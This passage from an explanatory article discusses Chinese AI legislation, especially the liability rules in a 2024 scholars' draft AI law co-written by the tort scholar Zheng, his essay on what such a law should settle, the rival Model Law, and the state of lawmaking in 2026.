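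Accidents involving automated or assisted driving still fall under the existing traffic and product liability rules. According to the court's commentary, as summarised in 第一财经's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), judges first divide responsibility among the parties to the accident. They then decide who within each party finally pays, for instance as between the driver and manufacturer of one car. This order partly resembles Zheng's one-stop principle, since the victim's claim comes before the argument about the software.

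The opinion's rule on shared liability between driver and manufacturer covers only cars with assisted driving. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks this is because a fully automated car has no driver, though someone inside might still be liable for failing to supervise it.

The legislature is considering a distinction close to Zheng's between AI that replaces a person and AI that assists one. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the legislature's standing committee for a first reading on 25 August 2026, has a separate chapter on automated cars. As Liu Xi reported, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic offences committed while automated driving was on. The ordinary rules would apply to cars with the function switched off and to cars that only assist the driver. The provision deals with offences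 and leaves compensation to other rules.

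## What part has Zheng taken in proposals for a Chinese AI law?

Zheng helped write a complete draft of a Chinese AI law in 2024 and then published an essay on how much such a law should settle.

The draft has no legal force. Chinese legal scholars sometimes write a proposed statute article by article and publish it in the hope that official drafters will use parts of it, but no official has to respond. By contrast, People's Daily reported that Justice Minister He Rong presented a government bill revising the Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature's standing committee in August 2026, on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet.

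In early 2024 it was unclear whether an official AI bill was coming. The State Council had announced in June 2023 that it was preparing to send one to the standing committee, but the legislature's plan, published that September, did not mention an AI law. The scholars' text at least gave people specific wording to debate.

Some of its ideas have since become binding without an AI law. Article 48 would require providers to add invisible labels to AI output, and visible ones where the public might be misled. Government measures in force since September 2025 also require both kinds of label, according to 检察日报 (Procuratorate Daily), though the regulators may not have taken the idea from the scholars.

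### The drafters and their text

Zheng is one of seven listed drafters. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law is listed first, and the others are Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. Zhang and colleagues present the text as joint work and credit no article to any one member. Zheng is a tort scholar, but he may not have written the liability rules, which differ in important ways from what he proposed alone later that year.

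The draft has 96 articles. A long chapter on promoting the industry follows the general principles and covers public computing power, shared public data and tax credits. Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, as long as the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source conspicuously.

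The next chapter sets out users' rights. If an AI system may seriously affect people's interests, they could ask for an explanation, reject a decision that the system made alone, and have the decision redone with human involvement. Employers could not dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI.

All developers and providers would have to assess security risks before offering a product or service. Heavier duties would apply to "critical AI", which includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models on which others build their own products) above a certain size and scale of use. The draft gives no figures for size, so a company could not tell from the text alone whether its model was critical. A provider would have seven working days to register after being notified that its system was critical.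 It would also need a security department, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and an annual risk assessment. Zhang explained in the May 2024 collection that singling out critical AI would lighten the burden on everyone else.

### Who would pay under the draft

Under Article 85, the provider of an ordinary AI system is liable for harm if it failed to meet its duties under the law, for example by skipping the risk assessment. If the system is critical AI, the provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. This presumption of fault is the draft's strictest rule for providers, but it is less strict than the no-fault liability Zheng later proposed for high-risk AI. Under the draft, victims can claim under no-fault liability only through the existing law on defective products, which Article 88 leaves available.

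The draft is also milder on users, who are liable under Article 86 only if they were at fault, however dangerous the system. In the earlier delivery robot example, the hotel is most naturally the user, so even if the robot counted as critical AI, the injured guest would have to prove that the hotel was careless. The guest might do better against the company that supplied the robot, because that company would then have to prove that it had taken care. But the draft defines providers simply as those who provide AI products and services, and a lawyer could argue that this includes a hotel offering robot deliveries.

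The draft and Zheng's articles are otherwise similar. Under both, a victim would normally sue the provider or user rather than the developer. A provider or user who has paid the victim could then recover the money from the maker or seller if the product was defective. Article 91 of the draft would let the victim claim first from the provider's or user's insurer, much as compulsory insurance pays first after a road accident.

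Where they differ, Zheng may have accepted a compromise in a group of seven or come to favour stricter rules later. No published account of the drafting shows which.

Another liability rule has drawn criticism. Under Article 87, if a user of an AI service infringes someone's rights, that person can notify the provider, which then shares liability for any further harm if it fails to act in time. Internet platforms have long relied on this kind of safe harbour. Pan Jingui, a law professor at SWUPL, argued in 检察日报 in October 2026 that it does not transfer easily to generative AI, because developers, unlike a platform that hosts someone else's video, shape the output when they choose the training data, design the model and filter its answers.

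Article 75, on self-driving cars, would require licences for testing, sale and commercial operation. Developers and providers would have to ensure that the cars are safe and do not discriminate unreasonably among other road users in an emergency. Users would have to follow traffic rules and the manual. A user who switched on automated driving in fog against the manual's warning would breach that duty, which fits what Zheng wrote about such drivers in 2018. But Article 95 excludes the use of AI for personal or family affairs from the whole law. Read literally, it would exempt someone driving to the supermarket from the user's duty in Article 75. Han Xuzhi, explaining the exclusion in the same collection, left private use to the Civil Code.

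Article 72, on medicine, would require the licences prescribed by law and allow AI decisions to be used only as a reference in medical work. In Zheng's terms, this would in effect ban AI that replaces a doctor. A hospital that used such a system would be breaking the law, so a patient would have strong evidence of fault. If a doctor reviewed a scan and missed the same tumour as the software, the patient's best claim under the draft might be against the software's provider. Diagnostic software probably counts as critical AI because it affects people's lives, and the provider would then have to prove that it was not at fault.

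Neither article specifies who compensates an injured person. A victim would have to combine the articles with the general liability rules and any applicable traffic or medical law.

### Zheng's essay of May 2024

Zheng defends this kind of incompleteness in the essay *人工智能法的表白、留白和补白*. The title plays on three words that end in the character for "white" or "blank". *表白* means declaring something openly, *留白* is a painter's term for leaving part of the paper empty, and *补白* means filling a blank space. Zheng argues that an AI law should state what is settled, leave open what is not, and let later laws fill the gaps.

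Zheng wants the law to turn the existing consensus on AI ethics into legal principles, adopt useful rules that local governments have already tried, and address the industry's major legal problems, including who is liable and what companies must do to comply.

The case for leaving gaps in an AI law has three parts. First, Zheng notes that no code has ever contained all the civil law its society needed. Even China's Civil Code leaves a good deal out, although its subject is far older than AI. Second, an AI law would combine public law, such as licensing, with private law, such as compensation, before scholars have agreed on its basic concepts. Third, "artificial intelligence" refers to things at three levels, and one statute can hardly cover them all.

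The levels are the technology itself, the elements it needs (algorithms, computing power and data), and its applications. For the elements, Zheng cites a 2020 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown centre that later translated the scholars' draft. The report describes machine learning systems as using computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. In a program that reads X-rays, for example, the machine learning method is part of the technology, the stored scans and the chips are elements, and diagnosing patients is the application.

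Zheng gives property in data as an example of a question the AI law should leave open. A hospital, its patients and the company that labelled its scans might all claim rights in the same data, and there is no agreement on who owns what. Zheng proposes that the AI law collect the data rules that already work and leave ownership to a later statute. The European Union's AI Act similarly sets rules for training data but leaves the protection of personal data to the General Data Protection Regulation.

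Applications need their own laws because their problems differ. Self-driving cars raise questions about accidents, face recognition about personal data, and generative AI about copyright. Zheng points to statutes on automated vehicles in Germany, Britain and South Korea, and to Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the first local ones in China. The AI law itself could have a chapter on typical problems, like the one in the scholars' draft, which Zheng says covers nine subjects: AI in public administration, courts, news and medicine, social media bots, biometric recognition, self-driving cars, social credit, and general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI fits the list poorly because it is a type of system with many uses.

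Zheng recommends clauses that apply unless other laws provide otherwise, to connect the AI law with later ones. Article 86 of the draft has such a clause for users' liability. Article 85, on providers, defers to other laws only on compensation limits.

The essay takes the three levels from Zheng's earlier article *人工智能立法的一般范畴* ("General Categories of AI Legislation"), published in *数字法治* in 2023 (issue 6, pages 55–75). Zheng was therefore writing about AI legislation in general before the scholars' draft came out.

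Han Xuzhi uses the same division but argues for a narrower AI law. Han thinks it should regulate only the development, provision and use of AI products and services, not the technology or its elements. In Han's view, splitting it into laws on algorithms, computing power and data would defeat its purpose and blur its border with internet law. Zheng would also leave much of the detail on the elements to other statutes, but wants the AI law to sum up the existing rules on them.

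The harder problem for Zheng's approach is deciding what counts as settled. Liability is among the matters the law would state, although it is one of the most disputed questions in the field. Leaving it open would not be neutral either, because without a statute most victims have to rely on ordinary fault liability. This would affect the outcome of cases straight away, whereas a gap on data ownership might do little harm for a few years.

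### The Model Law and the case for sector laws

The main rival to the scholars' draft was the Model Law, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English version of the August 2023 text. Zhou Hui, a researcher at the academy, described version 2.0 in the May 2024 collection.

The Model Law would require a company to get a permit before developing or providing anything on a published "negative list". Providers of other AI would only have to file a record with the authorities once they had enough users, and pure research and development off the list would need no filing. Zhou's group rejected grading AI by risk because unclear grades would make it hard for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs.

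The scholars' draft has no general permit system, and Article 49 requires a licence only where another law does. A start-up with a new recruitment program would assess the risks itself and could then offer it, though the authorities might later designate it as critical AI. Under the Model Law, the company would check whether its program was on the list of AI that needs approval. That is more predictable, but listed programs would have to wait for approval, and somebody would have to keep the list up to date. The Model Law would also put AI under a single national authority, while the scholars' draft divides supervision among existing departments and adds a body to coordinate them.

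The two camps are closer on leaving gaps in the law. Zhou also wanted the law to give only a direction on questions that nobody can yet answer, with room for later rules. Zhang Linghan, one of Zheng's co-drafters, called in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (2024) for a law in the style of a code's general provisions, with the details to follow gradually.

Cheng Ying went further on cars and medicine, recommending that sector laws set the conditions for road tests and decide how to divide liability for medical AI. Cheng thought the AI law itself should be "better coarse than fine", a phrase Zheng also uses. A traffic law can build on existing insurance and police procedures, and a medical law on existing rules about hospitals and devices. But some AI has no obvious sector. A hotel's delivery robot is not a road vehicle or a medical device, so anyone it harmed would depend on the general law, which Cheng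 wants to keep brief.

### Chinese AI legislation in late 2026

China still has no national AI law. In its 2026 plan, published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The standing committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It told the responsible bodies to research and draft such legislation, with review depending on circumstances. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told 法治日报 that China was regulating particular fields first and would pass a unified law when conditions were ripe. Zhi listed dividing liability among developers, providers and users as a task for the next three to five years.

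Others want faster progress. In *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025), MLex reported an appeal by Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law. In September 2026 Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for a Basic Law on AI, according to 中国科学报 (China Science Daily). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive law. Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, according to Caixin, a business news outlet.

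Like Zheng's scheme, that plan has a central general law and separate laws on elements and applications. The similarity is only weak evidence that Zheng influenced the plan, because many people divide AI into those three elements. The order also differs, since Zheng expected the AI law to come first and leave gaps for later statutes, but the legislature took up self-driving cars in August 2026, before any AI bill had reached it.

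Scholars are still writing their own drafts, and in October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published version 1.0 of another one. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said it combined specific protections for users with responses to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many prior procedures and heavy burdens on small firms. No published record yet connects Zheng with the Zhejiang draft, or shows Zheng advising on the official bill or commenting publicly on the 2026 plans.
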